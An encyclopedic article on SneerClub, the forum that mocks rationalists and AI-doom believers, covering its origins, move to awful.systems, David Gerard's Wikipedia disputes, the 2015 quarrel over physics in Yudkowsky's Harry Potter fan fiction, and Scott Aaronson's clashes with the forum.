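# SneerClub and "sneer": the forum that mocks rationalists and the label for dismissive critics

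## The forum r/SneerClub and its move to awful.systems

SneerClub is an online forum whose members collect and mock the writings of rationalists, effective altruists and people who expect artificial intelligence to end in catastrophe. It opened around 2015 as a subreddit, a volunteer-run forum on the discussion site Reddit, and in 2023 it added a second forum on awful.systems, a small independent server. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist community and one of the forum's favourite targets, who had used "sneer club" to mean any group that enjoys picking on chosen victims. Rationalists now use "sneer" to mean derision that lowers a person's standing without arguing the point, including derision from critics who have nothing to do with the forum.

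Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, the rationalists' main discussion site, in 2009 as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. He wanted a community built around long sequences of essays on how to think clearly. Its members discussed cognitive biases, probability theory, prediction markets, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and AI. Yudkowsky had at first advocated superhuman AI but came to believe that a carelessly designed one could destroy humanity. According to the blogger tracingwoodgrains, rationalists did not found effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, but they joined it early and eagerly. Many of the same people read Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Not the critic who counts* (2017), listed Alexander, Yudkowsky and the economist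 Robin Hanson among SneerClub's typical targets.

### A name taken from an insult

Yudkowsky's remarks on sneer clubs began as an explanation of why some people disliked his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), which he published in instalments from 2010 to 2015. The story was popular, but it drew hostility on Dark Lord Potter, a forum for readers of darker Harry Potter fiction. LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* reproduces his remarks without a date. He says in them that HPMOR was not yet "dark and gritty" when it first won acclaim, so he probably wrote them well after the serial began.

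Yudkowsky argues that some people enjoy getting together to pick on "designated targets". When one of them lands what feels like a good hit, the others offer congratulations, and the pleasure keeps everyone coming back. He expects such a club to attract people high in the "Dark Triad", psychologists' term for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. His first example is RationalWiki, a website that rebuts and ridicules pseudoscience. He guesses that its editors started by sneering at homeopathy, decided they were funny and incisive, and moved on to everything else, including the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. His other example is Dark Lord Potter, whose members looked down on fan fiction they thought inferior and considered themselves an elite, until an outsider's story won praise from established authors and threatened their rank. He also points to a common resentment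 of nerds, whom others suspect of thinking that science makes them superior.

Yudkowsky hedges nearly every step of this argument ("I expect", "I suspect", "I infer"), and his only evidence is his impression of two websites. He also had a stake in both cases, since RationalWiki's editors had attacked LessWrong and Dark Lord Potter's members had attacked his story. But by his reasoning, a group can be a sneer club and still be right about its targets, and that point doesn't depend on his claims about psychology. He believes that God does not exist, yet he calls atheists who gather to sneer at believers bullies.

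The LessWrong Wiki tentatively traces the subreddit's founders to r/badphilosophy, a subreddit for ridiculing poor philosophical argument. Members who later explained the forum to newcomers gave a similar account, saying that posts about Yudkowsky and LessWrong kept appearing on several subreddits that mocked bad academic work. Many of the posts fitted none of those subreddits well, and SneerClub gave them a single place. The wiki is inconsistent about the founding date. Its opening line gives 2016, but it also quotes a sidebar slogan, "producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015". The year was probably 2015, since the slogan comes from the founders' own circle.

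The moderators put Yudkowsky's description of bullies in their sidebar, the column beside the posts where a subreddit normally explains its purpose. This baffled newcomers, and some regulars liked that. When one visitor asked for a plain description, a member replied that this would be "no fun" and that working out how the text applied was a sort of rite of passage.

### What happens in the threads

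A thread often starts with something a rationalist or effective altruist has written, followed by jokes about it. In one, a member posted an EA grantmaker's case for spending tens of thousands of dollars on copies of HPMOR for winners of mathematics olympiads. The grantmaker had admitted to knowing little about the team and not strongly endorsing it, which the member sarcastically called "solid research". Others replied that winners were supposed to get a reward, not a punishment, and that the losers would get two copies. The "solid research" comment identifies a real weakness in the case for the grant, but the replies are just jokes, and a reader has to find the objection among them.

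Many regulars have described coming to the forum after reading Slate Star Codex. One of them still thought that rationalists had good stated goals, and hoped to learn what had gone wrong so as not to repeat it. This member complained that a typical essay took a doubtful premise for granted, such as that some races are smarter than others, and then reasoned carefully from it to a reactionary conclusion. Another regular had studied psychology and came to think that Yudkowsky took ideas from that field, watered them down and gave them new names. One member said that what united the forum politically was not being Nazis, and a self-described Marxist estimated that Marxists were a minority there but more common than in the general population.

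Members agree less about what the forum is for. Some call it a place to vent, while others have wanted to discuss in earnest why the rationalist project had gone bad and how somebody might do it differently. A standing joke was that members were "jocks who beat up nerds", a play on Yudkowsky's picture of them. One member explained to a puzzled newcomer that most people there were nerds themselves.

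Members sometimes argue seriously rather than mock for applause. A newcomer considering a career in AI safety politely asked why they thought work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) was charlatanry, and the polite question drew a reply of several paragraphs. The member wrote that nobody can measure the probability of a machine takeover, so the figures rationalists use in their calculations are guesses, which should not be used to divert money from known dangers such as mass extinction. The member added that intelligence might consist of trade-offs, in which case a machine could not simply maximise it. A second member objected that somebody ought to fund experts to study exactly these questions. The newcomer thanked the first member and began to think about global health and animal welfare instead.

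When asked in another thread why the replies to newcomers were so hostile, one SneerClub member answered that any subreddit for making fun of a group will attract "people who are just hostile by disposition", however much the group deserves it. The member thought that only strict moderation could prevent this, and gave other mocking subreddits as examples of forums that had turned into plain bullying. This view is close to Yudkowsky's own prediction.

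In November 2021 a regular talked about the forum on a philosophy podcast, and members discussed the episode in the thread *it's out! Embrace The Void podcast*. One wrote that SneerClub "is not, and never has been, a serious place". The guest mostly agreed and hoped never to be seen as helping to make it one, but added that "a shocking amount of dirt on these people" happened to turn up there. Both points matter to rationalists' complaints about the forum, because members claim the latitude given to jokes while also collecting damaging information about the people they mock.

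### Leaving Reddit

In 2023 Reddit decided to charge some outside developers for access to its application programming interface (API), which outside apps use to read and post to the site. Many volunteer moderators closed their forums in protest on 12 June. Nearly 7,200 subreddits had closed by 10:15 that morning, New York time, according to *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark* (Morris, 2023). Reddit had promised to exempt moderation tools from the charges, but many moderators relied on third-party apps and archives of Reddit data, the Cornell researcher Sarah Gilbert told Fortune (2023). She added that the official app did not work for people with impaired vision. Some forums reopened after the planned 48 hours, but others stayed closed.

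SneerClub's new home, awful.systems, dates from the same year. The server is part of Lemmy, a network of independently run forum sites that exchange posts, so someone with an account on one can subscribe and reply on the others. Whoever runs a Lemmy server sets its terms, and no company can start charging for access to it. Lemmy also gives moderators more control over who comes in. The moderators of awful.systems say they ban "race scientists", people who argue for inborn differences in intelligence between races, as "unsuitable for the server". Independence from a company and control over who takes part probably explain much of SneerClub's choice.

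The awful.systems server hosts the forum's old Reddit discussions as "r/SneerClub archives", including the original posts and replies, so anyone can still read them without going through Reddit.

The subreddit survived. In mid-2024, a poster on awful.systems wrote that "the return", apparently to Reddit, was inspired by headlines about Google's AI search summaries repeating Reddit jokes as fact. The poster reasoned that if Reddit was going to sell its data to Google, members might as well flood the site with sludge. By 2026, the moderators' sidebar on awful.systems linked to "our twin at Reddit", and members were copying posts between the two. One post went to awful.systems because Reddit would not accept its link to the newsletter of Curtis Yarvin, the far-right blogger.

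### awful.systems in 2025 and 2026

The new sidebar invites members to hurl "ordure at the TREACLES", especially those close to LessWrong. TREACLES is an anagram of TESCREAL, an acronym that critics of Silicon Valley coined for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these are beliefs about technology transforming humanity, and the critics group all seven together. Posts about the AI industry are welcome if they have enough to do with AI doom.

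The next rule matters most for the quarrel with rationalists: "This is sneer club, not debate club. Unless it's amusing debate." A rationalist who answers a criticism there breaks the rules unless the answer is entertaining. Moderators have some reason for this, since arguments would soon crowd out most other posts if the forum's targets could dispute every point, and members remember mass visits from hostile rationalists on Reddit. The rule also makes the forum unlikely to correct its own errors through argument.

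The community is small. A server that mirrors it listed 969 readers around the start of October 2024, and another listed 1,247 in about April 2026, a rise of some 29 per cent. The 25 most recent posts at the later date went back about four months, a rate of roughly six a month, and most had fewer than forty votes. Some members were mocking an old Scott Alexander essay about a godlike AI. Another had gone through nonprofit tax filings and bankruptcy court papers, which readers can check, and offered a hypothesis about who owned Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference campus in Berkeley.

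Most of the discussion has moved to TechTakes, a sister community on the same server that covers the technology industry as a whole. TechTakes hosts the Stubsack, a weekly thread for remarks too slight for their own post. The *Stubsack* (2026) for the week ending 1 February drew 209 posts from 47 people, far more than one would guess from SneerClub's front page. The standing introduction encourages contributors to "go forth and be mid", and the ban on debate applies there too. So the label "SneerClub" now covers a few dozen regular contributors across two communities, whose interests have widened from Yudkowsky to AI companies in general.

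### David Gerard and the Wikipedia article

The Stubsack's introduction gives David Gerard, the forum's most public participant, "credit and/or blame" for starting it. Gerard is a systems administrator who has written two books against cryptocurrency. He has been a volunteer administrator of Wikipedia since 2004, helps run RationalWiki, and posts regularly to SneerClub under his own name. The 2021 podcast guest called him an "esteemed friend".

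Gerard joined LessWrong in October 2010 and wrote more than three thousand comments there, most of them earnest and civil, according to a long article about him that tracingwoodgrains published in 2024. Yudkowsky said at the time that Gerard was often critical but not a troll. He also gave Gerard detailed advice on RationalWiki's article about cold fusion, and told him that "the right to mock has to be earned, not stolen". Gerard drifted away in 2014. Discussions of race and IQ had repelled him, and he had come to associate the site with neoreaction, an online far-right movement that wants to replace democracy with unitary rule.

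The article's main charge is that Gerard then used Wikipedia against his former companions. According to tracingwoodgrains, he became the chief custodian of its page on LessWrong, cut favourable material, and worked to tie the site to neoreaction and to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to build it. In the best-documented episode, Gerard helped to research, edit and publicise a book on neoreaction by his friend Elizabeth Sandifer. He then cited a mutual acquaintance's essay about the book on the Wikipedia page as evidence of LessWrong's link to neoreaction. He had earlier added a survey in which fewer than 2 per cent of LessWrong's members called themselves neoreactionaries, but he later removed it.

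A second charge concerns Scott Alexander, who in 2020 asked the *New York Times* not to print his full legal name. Gerard sent the paper's reporter what he called "SO MUCH material" and encouraged him to use the name. On Wikipedia, Gerard repeatedly restored a reference to an academic paper that Alexander had published under his full name. Other editors complained of a conflict of interest.

Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, so a sceptical reader can check most of these claims. The article's account of Gerard's motives, which presents him as someone who loved the old internet and felt spurned by it, is guesswork. Its author admits to "strong opinions" and says he is not a disinterested observer. He also concedes that many of the edits were defensible individually, and that the first press report to connect neoreactionaries with LessWrong was accurate, since a few did post there.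 His case rests on the pattern of edits. It concerns one man's conduct on another website, so it is little evidence about SneerClub's other regulars.

Asked for comment, Gerard replied, "I can't see this as any sort of productive use of my time". He had defended himself before, in disputes on Wikipedia and on LessWrong. In 2017 he argued that a site's loudest critic is an expert on it. When editors pointed to his mockery of effective altruists elsewhere, he answered that opposing a fringe movement does not compromise an editor the way promoting one does.

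## The 2015 dispute over the physics in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story

The central criticism in a 2015 dispute over HPMOR was about physics, so anyone who knows some undergraduate quantum mechanics can check it, whereas outsiders can only guess at Gerard's motives.

The critic, su3su2u1, was a pseudonymous Tumblr blogger who reviewed the story chapter by chapter. The pseudonym spells out SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1), the symmetry behind the standard model of particle physics. Around the time the story ended in March 2015, su3su2u1's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review* gave it 1.5 stars out of 5 and called it an "overly long nerd power fantasy". The reviewer renamed the hero "Hariezer", after Yudkowsky's first name. The review of chapter 2 ends by warning readers not to donate to Yudkowsky's AI research institute, because most of the money would go into "blog posts and fan fiction".

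According to su3su2u1, most of the story's scientific references were wrong, and readers who didn't look them up would probably absorb "dozens of incorrect ideas". In chapter 3, for example, Harry uses the bystander effect, a finding about individuals who fail to help when others are present, to explain why whole countries did not come to Britain's aid. More broadly, su3su2u1 complained that Harry hardly ever experiments and instead looks at a problem, thinks hard and knows the answer. But the reviewer also praised the action scenes, some clever changes to Rowling's plot and parts of chapter 4, which suggests that the reviews were not written only to hurt Yudkowsky.

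Yudkowsky replied on Reddit that the science criticisms were "fake", according to *Typical Sneer Fallacy*, a post by the LessWrong member calef published on 1 September 2015. A commenter under the post quoted Yudkowsky's reasoning. He thought su3su2u1 was "clearly making up most of it", so nobody should be surprised if the rest was made up too. He wrote that if somebody claimed to find science errors in every post by Scott Aaronson or Scott Alexander, he would not expect even one of them to be real. This is a sensible way to treat a long list of accusations one has no time to check, provided the accused author is as reliable as those two, but it cannot settle whether any particular accusation is right. Several physicists then joined the Reddit thread and told Yudkowsky that one of the criticisms was correct.

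### Energy, unitarity and a cat

The disputed line comes from chapter 2, where Professor McGonagall turns into a cat to prove that magic exists. Harry protests that she has violated conservation of energy, the law that total energy never changes. A small cat has far less mass than a woman, and mass is a form of energy. TV Tropes' *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* reproduces the exchange, in which he adds that the law follows from "the form of the quantum Hamiltonian". The Hamiltonian is the mathematical object that represents a system's energy and determines how the system changes over time. Harry then says, "Rejecting it destroys unitarity and then you get FTL signalling!" Unitarity is the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one, and FTL means faster than light.

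su3su2u1 had several objections. McGonagall had already levitated Harry's father, which breaks the same law, and Harry had found that anticlimactic. A wizard who could levitate water from the bottom of the Hoover Dam back to the top could run its generators for ever. The more serious objection was that conservation of energy has a different basis from unitarity. A theorem of the mathematician Emmy Noether connects it to time: energy stays constant if the laws of physics are the same today as they were yesterday. If the laws changed from day to day, energy could appear or vanish while the probabilities still summed to one.

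A short calculation shows that the reviewer was right about this. In quantum mechanics a state |ψ⟩ changes according to the Schrödinger equation,

iħ d|ψ⟩/dt = H(t)|ψ⟩,

where ħ is a constant and H(t) is the Hamiltonian, which may itself vary with time. The total probability is ⟨ψ|ψ⟩, and its rate of change works out as

d⟨ψ|ψ⟩/dt = (i/ħ) ⟨ψ|(H† − H)|ψ⟩.

Here H† is H with its rows and columns swapped and every i replaced by −i. Physicists require H to be Hermitian (H† = H) so that measured energies are real numbers. The right-hand side is then zero, so the total probability stays at 1. This step holds even if H changes over time.

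The result for energy does depend on that assumption. Most quantum states have no definite energy, as *Energy Conservation and Non-Conservation in Quantum Mechanics* (2021) explains for lay readers, but every state has an average energy around which measurements fluctuate. This average is ⟨H⟩ = ⟨ψ|H|ψ⟩. When one differentiates it, the terms that come from the changing state cancel, and what remains is

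d⟨H⟩/dt = ⟨∂H/∂t⟩.

If H is fixed, the average energy is constant, as Harry says. If H changes with time, the average energy will usually change too, but the total probability is still 1.

An electron in a magnetic field behaves like a tiny magnet because it has a property called spin. A measurement along the field gives one of two energies, +E or −E, where E is proportional to the field's strength. If the chance of +E is 80 per cent and the chance of −E is 20 per cent, the average energy is 0.8E − 0.2E = 0.6E. Doubling the field's strength without changing its direction changes the possible energies to +2E and −2E. The chances stay the same, because a field along this axis can't flip the spin from one state to the other. The average energy therefore doubles to 1.2E, while the probabilities still sum to one.

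### What can be said for Yudkowsky's line

A defender could correctly point out that the extra energy in this example comes from the magnet's power supply, so the technician hasn't broken conservation of energy. But the algebra is the same for an entire universe whose laws change with time, and such a universe has no outside power supply. Its energy would not stay constant, even though its evolution would still be unitary.

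A better defence is that Harry is reasoning from physics as he knows it, in which the Hamiltonian of the universe is fixed. The state then evolves by a single formula, exp(−iHt/ħ), which implies both conservation of energy and unitarity. Someone who sees energy vanish learns that the formula fails, and so loses the usual reason to believe in unitarity. Harry would have good reason to worry about unitarity, but he says that it is gone, which doesn't follow, because unitarity could still hold even if the formula fails.

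The last step in Harry's chain, from broken unitarity to signals faster than light, is sounder. Suppose two people far apart each hold one particle from an entangled pair, prepared so that both will show 0 or both will show 1, with even odds. Quantum mechanics gets probabilities by squaring numbers called amplitudes. If one person could apply a non-unitary operation that doubled the amplitude for 0, and the probabilities then rescaled to sum to one, the odds of 0 would become 4 to 1 for both particles. The other person would immediately see more zeros, at any distance, and could read a message from a long run of pairs. So su3su2u1's claim that none of this has much to do with faster-than-light signalling is fair about energy but too quick about unitarity. The review is also imprecise in naming thermodynamics as the "deep area of physics" behind conservation of energy, a few lines before it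 gives Noether's deeper explanation, but neither mistake makes Harry's inference from energy to unitarity valid.

Yudkowsky had promised on the story's website that all its science was standard except where he said otherwise, and he did not list this line among the exceptions. That makes it harder to blame the mistake on Harry, who is eleven, although su3su2u1 allows that Yudkowsky may have made some of Harry's errors deliberately.

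One commenter on *Typical Sneer Fallacy* thought Yudkowsky was "basically correct" on the physics. The commenter said his critics had seen a big jump in the argument and matched it to the nearest error they knew, without trying to work out what he meant, and called "sneer" "a pretty appropriate description" of this. The commenter would have respected the criticism that Harry relies on one fragile part of physics after a closely related part has failed. That is a fair point about Harry's situation, and close to the better defence above. But the commenter used the label in place of an argument and did not supply the steps that would fill the jump, although a few lines of algebra could decide the question. When pressed to say what exactly Yudkowsky had got right, the commenter answered, "I was very vague because I was not interested in engaging with you".

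Yudkowsky may have conceded the point. A reply to the same commenter said that Yudkowsky had eventually admitted an error, or at least that he "may have misunderstood". The commenter answered that by this standard "Gauss the Sane", apparently another party to the Reddit argument, had admitted that Yudkowsky was correct. This answer has some merit. Yudkowsky may have meant that he misread an opponent rather than that he got the physics wrong, so the phrase is weak evidence of a full retraction.

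### The Typical Sneer Fallacy

calef, who is also a physicist, agreed with su3su2u1 about energy but wanted to write about how people take criticism. The post starts with four ways of enjoying a film. Some people look for what the film-makers did well, and calef claims to watch this way about 70 per cent of the time. Some just want entertainment (15 per cent). Others enjoy working out what went wrong, from plot holes to bad directing, and how somebody could have fixed it (12 per cent). The last 3 per cent of calef's viewing is "Sneer", in which half-drunk friends pile on the film's flaws with little thought and the film is mostly an excuse to be rowdy.

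People who watch films differently can misunderstand each other when they go to the cinema together. To someone who loved the film, six fault-finders can look like six sneerers, and "That movie was dumb" can sound like "You are dumb". calef admits that the speaker sometimes does mean this. The Typical Sneer Fallacy is to ignore or take offence at sincere criticism because one has "mistakenly identified it as coming purely from sneer". calef considered su3su2u1 a fault-finder and thought Yudkowsky had committed the fallacy "pretty extravagantly".

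The definition conflates whether a criticism is sincere with whether it is true. calef describes the dismissed criticism as "actually true, to the extent that it represents someone's sincere beliefs", but sincere people are often wrong, and Yudkowsky himself had allowed in his remarks on sneer clubs that a malicious critic can be right. If su3su2u1 had written every word out of spite, Yudkowsky would have committed no fallacy by this definition, yet his physics would be just as wrong. Some commenters doubted that the reviewer had enjoyed HPMOR even as a fault-finder, but that has no bearing on whether the equation is correct either.

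calef thought that the habit does lasting damage. People who make this mistake have lost, "at least a little bit", the ability to tell what sincere criticism looks like, and they will also take it for a personal attack. The post imagines a red tribe that ignores everything the blue tribe says because "all the blues ever do is sneer". Once a group believes this, it has no way to learn from the blues that it is wrong. The danger is plausible, but one quarrel on Reddit is weak evidence that rationalists had reached that state. LessWrong's readers gave the post a positive score, and several of them defended the reviews.

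### Objections in the comments

One reader didn't object to sneering itself but thought sneerers needed to make solid points. This reader wrote that nobody will dig one diamond out of a pile of crap, and that people who want criticism will reasonably look for it elsewhere. calef accepted that snark often backfires but denied that the reviews were mostly made up, and reported both agreeing with them and enjoying HPMOR. Another commenter cited the review of chapter 96, in which su3su2u1 complains, largely in capitals, that Harry assumes the Resurrection Stone cannot raise the dead and never investigates it. That is a real objection to a story about scientific method. The first reader's remark is still sound advice for a busy reader, but it is less useful to Yudkowsky, because someone else had already searched the reviews for good points by the time physicists were arguing with him about one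 particular sentence.

The same reader argued that it is reasonable to trust criticism less when the critic shows some motive other than finding the truth. calef replied that the reader had dismissed the example on the basis of a quotation in which Yudkowsky did the same, and that the aim was to learn how to judge criticism from the other side. Both have a point, because a critic's evident dislike is a reason to be less confident in claims one hasn't checked, such as the claim that most of HPMOR's science is wrong, but it doesn't affect a calculation that readers can do themselves.

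Another objector called the films a preamble, "written to generate priming and framing" for an attack on Yudkowsky. The post named him as an example of a bad habit, left the physics to a Reddit thread, and then treated the general lesson as the real subject, which the objector thought would offend anyone's sense of fairness. To check the charge, a reader would have to work through a long and contentious argument about fan fiction, and the objector asked, "Whoever is going to do that?" In reply, calef said that the post linked to nearly all the evidence, and offered to go through the physics with anyone interested. But calef admitted writing the post because Yudkowsky "very publicly committed" the fallacy, though calef denied wanting to assassinate his character: "I think Eliezer is pretty cool." So the objector was right about what prompted the post. The charge was easier to check than either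 of them suggested, since the disputed line is one sentence long, and calef could have put the calculation in the post.

calef had also predicted that readers would respond to the example along party lines. A commenter called this "a handy immunizing strategy", since anyone who objected would seem to prove the point. It is the same fault that calef had found in Yudkowsky, a reason to discount critics before hearing them.

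Other commenters offered practical advice. One imagined Bob, whose friend Sally tells him that his breath smells, and suggested that he wait until he no longer feels insulted before he answers. Another thought that Bob should first work out why Sally was telling him. A third advised him to ask an independent person whether it was true, since people sometimes lie about such things.

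## Scott Aaronson's complaint against the forum and the answers to it

On 11 October 2017, two years after the HPMOR quarrel over one sentence of physics, Aaronson published "Not the critic who counts" on his blog. This complaint was much broader, covering everything he had read on SneerClub, where members regularly mocked him. The title comes from a speech in which Theodore Roosevelt ranked the man "in the arena" above the critic who points out his stumbles.

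Aaronson wrote that SneerClub members take sentences out of context to make nerds look like right-wing villains. In one of his examples, a character in a Yudkowsky story says that another character has no reason to be there, and SneerClub took this to mean that Yudkowsky thinks people unlike himself have no reason to exist. In another, SneerClub suspected rationalists of being neoreactionaries because they had talked to neoreactionaries, even though they had argued against them. Aaronson doesn't quote a thread for either example, so it is hard to tell how much he exaggerated.

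He also thought that nothing a target did could satisfy the forum. He compared it to RoastMe, a subreddit where people post photographs of themselves and invite strangers to insult them. The strangers always find something to insult, however attractive or interesting the person is, and he thought this took away much of the insults' power. He imagined that if a SneerClub target called the weather nice, somebody would reply with a tirade about people who can't go outside. He found this liberating, since there was no point in trying to appease such critics.

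Aaronson's last complaint was that members never discussed the ideas they mocked. He had expected someone to occasionally stop joking and ask whether minds far cleverer than ours are possible and, if not, what principle rules them out. "That never happens", he wrote. By contrast, he learned something from Slate Star Codex even when he vehemently disagreed with it. "Never" is too strong for the forum's whole history, because one member did address this question by telling a newcomer that intelligence might consist of trade-offs.

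Aaronson's second example of sneering in the post was a blog by the mathematician Nikolai Ivanov, called "Stop Timothy Gowers! !!!" after a famous colleague. Several readers protested that Aaronson had misrepresented Ivanov, and one said that the part he described made up no more than a tenth of the blog. They were accusing him of the fault he had found in SneerClub, judging a writer by the most provocative part of his work. Aaronson wasn't sure about the percentage but thought the objection would be more persuasive if the blog had a different title. He also admitted he hadn't noticed that Ivanov had more or less stopped posting years before.

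### Eli Schiff's reply

A commenter named Eli Schiff called the post "incredibly anti-critical". He argued that harsh criticism is central to the pursuit of knowledge, and that Aaronson was wrong to treat critics as lesser people than those they criticise. Aaronson answered that he had nothing against harsh criticism of ideas, especially when the critic goes on to build something better, but that sneering was "almost by definition" not the useful kind. He added that he would have enjoyed a good joke at his own expense and was disappointed to find almost nothing on SneerClub funny.

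Schiff replied that criticism "needn't be constructive, nor useful to the person being criticized". He thought sneering had a place for the same reason satire does, and that one could call Aaronson's own post a sneer at critics who lacked decorum. He disagreed with most of the forum's opinions and hadn't found it funny, but he was glad it existed because one of its members might someday write a substantive critique of Aaronson.

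Schiff was right that critics don't have to be constructive. The physicists who corrected Yudkowsky, for example, had no duty to improve his novel. Aaronson's definition of sneering as useless also settles less than he thought, because someone still has to show that what SneerClub's members write fits it. Schiff's charge that the post was itself a sneer is weaker, since the post contains reasons that a reader can test as well as a mocking parody.

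Aaronson said he would gladly read any serious critique from the forum. He warned that serious critics of a field tend to end up inside it, because its thoughtful members are keen to talk to them, and said this had happened to him with the rationalists. When a thread about his post appeared on SneerClub and vanished before anyone had commented, he concluded that the moderators could "dish it out but have trouble taking it". This was less fair, since he gave no evidence of who had deleted the thread or why.

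### What the habit cost him

Aaronson went on reading the forum for more than a year. In February 2019, he announced in *De-sneering my life* that he had stopped a little over a month earlier. He said he had been spending hours on it every week and lying awake wondering why two thousand Redditors hated him and what he could say to make them hate him less. In the comments, he compared checking the forum to injecting heroin. He wrote that quitting had been a "pure, unmitigated improvement" to his life and that anyone who doubted this could ask his wife and children.

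Aaronson put much of the blame on himself. Childhood bullying had left part of him convinced that society hates nerds, and he kept looking for proof. SneerClub's members noticed this and ridiculed him for it, but also begged him to stop reading them. He compared them to muggers who lecture a man about his exaggerated fear of muggers. He finally began to feel more pity than fear when he read what the moderators and one persistent attacker posted elsewhere on Reddit. The attacker had insulted the mathematician Michael Atiyah in a thread commemorating him, a few days after his death.

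Aaronson also wrote that the forum had adopted "nastiness and bad faith" as explicit principles. Bad faith means arguing for some purpose other than the stated one, such as hurting the target. A commenter pointed out that he had given no evidence of it. The sidebar's borrowed description of bullies, taken literally, supports the charge of nastiness, but people who announce that they have come to sneer are not acting in bad faith, because they are open about their purpose.

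Another commenter relayed a SneerClub member's claim that the forum had written about Aaronson only because he kept writing about it, and had stopped when he did. Aaronson replied that members had attacked him before he mentioned them, but that he wouldn't look for the posts because that would mean going back to the forum.

In April a former subscriber apologised to Aaronson for having "inflated the number" that caused such distress. He had admired Aaronson for years and had thought SneerClub was a collection of the worst comments from another subreddit. So not all of the forum's two thousand subscribers hated Aaronson.

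### The Culture War thread

The other subreddit was r/slatestarcodex, where readers discussed Scott Alexander's blog. Its moderators had confined arguments about race, gender and party politics to a single "Culture War thread" so that everyone else could avoid them. The thread soon drew thousands of comments a week, some from people who had never heard of the blog, and SneerClub's members searched it for material. In early 2019 the moderators closed it at Alexander's request, and some of them opened a new subreddit, r/TheMotte, to continue it. Aaronson, one of the friends who had urged Alexander to cut his ties with the thread, praised the decision to close it in his post.

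A commenter signing as "sad anon" replied with what they called a desperate plea. For more than two years they had argued in the thread, mostly calmly, against people who agreed that online feminism sometimes goes too far and then concluded that black people were genetically inferior and that whites should have their own state. Other readers upvoted these comments and downvoted the replies. "We lost that debate", sad anon wrote, because the racists outnumbered their opponents and had unlimited time. Other liberals left, which made the imbalance worse, and sad anon gave up and began to read SneerClub as a "cathartic break". Slate Star Codex had been their favourite blog. They didn't much blame Alexander for giving such people a platform, but they did blame him for denying that the thread was biased.

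Alexander had set out his evidence a few days before, in Slate Star Codex's *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019). In his reader survey, 51 per cent of those who took part in the thread placed themselves left of centre and 49 per cent right of centre. About 14 per cent viewed Donald Trump at least somewhat favourably, compared with 40 per cent of the general population. Seven per cent identified as alt-right, a loose far-right movement, and one person identified as a neo-Nazi. He had also picked ten comments at random and judged four neutral, three left-wing and three conservative. Alexander, who admitted that he rarely read the thread, suspected that it felt right-wing to liberals from the San Francisco area because they had never spent time anywhere with many conservatives.

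Sad anon's main objection was that a survey counts each user once, but readers of the thread see every comment a user writes. If the right-wing 49 per cent each wrote twice as many comments as the left-wing 51 per cent, the right would write about 66 per cent of the comments, and Alexander's survey figures would stay the same. Sad anon argued that sampling random comments doesn't help much either, because most of them are about nothing in particular, and one would have to sample comments about race or Trump. Ten comments are also too few. If half of all comments were conservative, a random sample of ten would still contain three or fewer conservative comments about 17 per cent of the time.

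Another commenter linked to a survey in which the subreddit's users came out on the left of the Political Compass, an online quiz. Sad anon replied that the quiz is notorious for putting nearly everyone there, and offered links that they called cherry-picked. One led to a defence of white nationalism that had received glowing praise and hardly any counterargument, and another to a comment advocating violence against the left, which some users had disputed. They also cited an analysis of a different survey, in which right-wingers outnumbered left-wingers among frequent commenters on Alexander's blog.

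The cherry-picked links are good evidence that such comments could win approval in the thread, but not of how often they did. The analysis of frequent commenters supports the objection about sampling, though it describes a neighbouring community. Several other former participants gave accounts much like sad anon's. One said that calling out a user who wanted an ethnostate could get someone banned, and that SneerClub, despite its uncharitable sneering, at least let people call a white nationalist a white nationalist. None of this gives a figure for the whole thread, but it shows that Alexander's survey couldn't rule out what these people described.

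Aaronson defended the principle of open debate. He wrote that nobody thinks Reddit's executives agree with every racist comment they fail to delete, and he saw value in a place that would hear anyone who kept to basic norms of conversation. SneerClub had prompted him to spend some hours in the thread, where he found appalling comments but also, "as often as not", calm replies to them. He argued that decent people had sneered at Hitler in the 1930s and at Trump more recently, that sneering had failed both times, and that bringing such views into the open might work better. One commenter questioned the history, pointing out that much of the German elite looked down on Hitler but allied with him anyway. As for the calm replies, sad anon said they had written some of them.

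Another reader thought a community should meet a higher standard than a platform such as Reddit. Aaronson eventually said he didn't know how biased the thread had been. He wondered whether its unhappy readers had sought out whatever would outrage them, as he had on SneerClub. He thought the answer hardly mattered, since the thread could keep whatever value it had without Alexander's name on it.

Alexander moved the thread because of harassment, not bias. Strangers had told people who shared his writing that they were promoting a Nazi site. Some posted his real name, some told his friends to drop him, and somebody offered money for information that would discredit him. One person rang the clinic where he worked, pretending to be a patient, and tried to get him fired. He had a nervous breakdown, and friends advised him to let the thread go. He wanted to write about AI and effective charity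 without a harassment campaign around him. Nine moderators and other interested people voted 5–4 to close the thread. He blamed part of the abuse on his own opinions and bad judgement rather than on the thread.

Alexander gave no links and few specifics, to avoid encouraging his tormentors, and he accepted that this made his account harder to prove. He mentioned a subreddit devoted to mocking him, with more than 2,000 readers, that had declared victory when the thread closed. This must be SneerClub, but he did not say that its members had called the clinic or published his name.

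Aaronson thought it absurd for people who admired Alexander to join SneerClub to change his mind, and compared it to joining the Taliban out of love for America. A commenter who had also left because of the thread advised him to drop such comparisons. The commenter thought most ordinary members by then were refugees from Slate Star Codex who criticised both Scotts harshly without hating them, while the moderators and old guard were trolls. Even some users of The Motte, a successor site to the thread, sympathised with people who leave. In *Small-Scale Question Sunday for November 20, 2022* (2022), one of them compared SneerClub to forums for former Christians and Muslims, and said its members were upset with rationalists for various reasons, "sometimes, good reason!"

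### Looking for substance in the archive

Readers can use the forum's old threads to check Aaronson's charge that its members never engage with the questions. The thread about giving HPMOR to mathematics olympiad winners, *Let's use $30,000 dollars to give away (already freely available) Harry Potter*, contains specific objections as well as jokes about punishing the winners. The grantmaker had written that HPMOR was the most reviewed Harry Potter story on fanfiction.net. One member looked up the numbers and replied that *Rebuilding* had 37,308 reviews to HPMOR's 34,692. Another complained, as su3su2u1 had, that a book meant to teach scientific thinking contains hardly any experiments.

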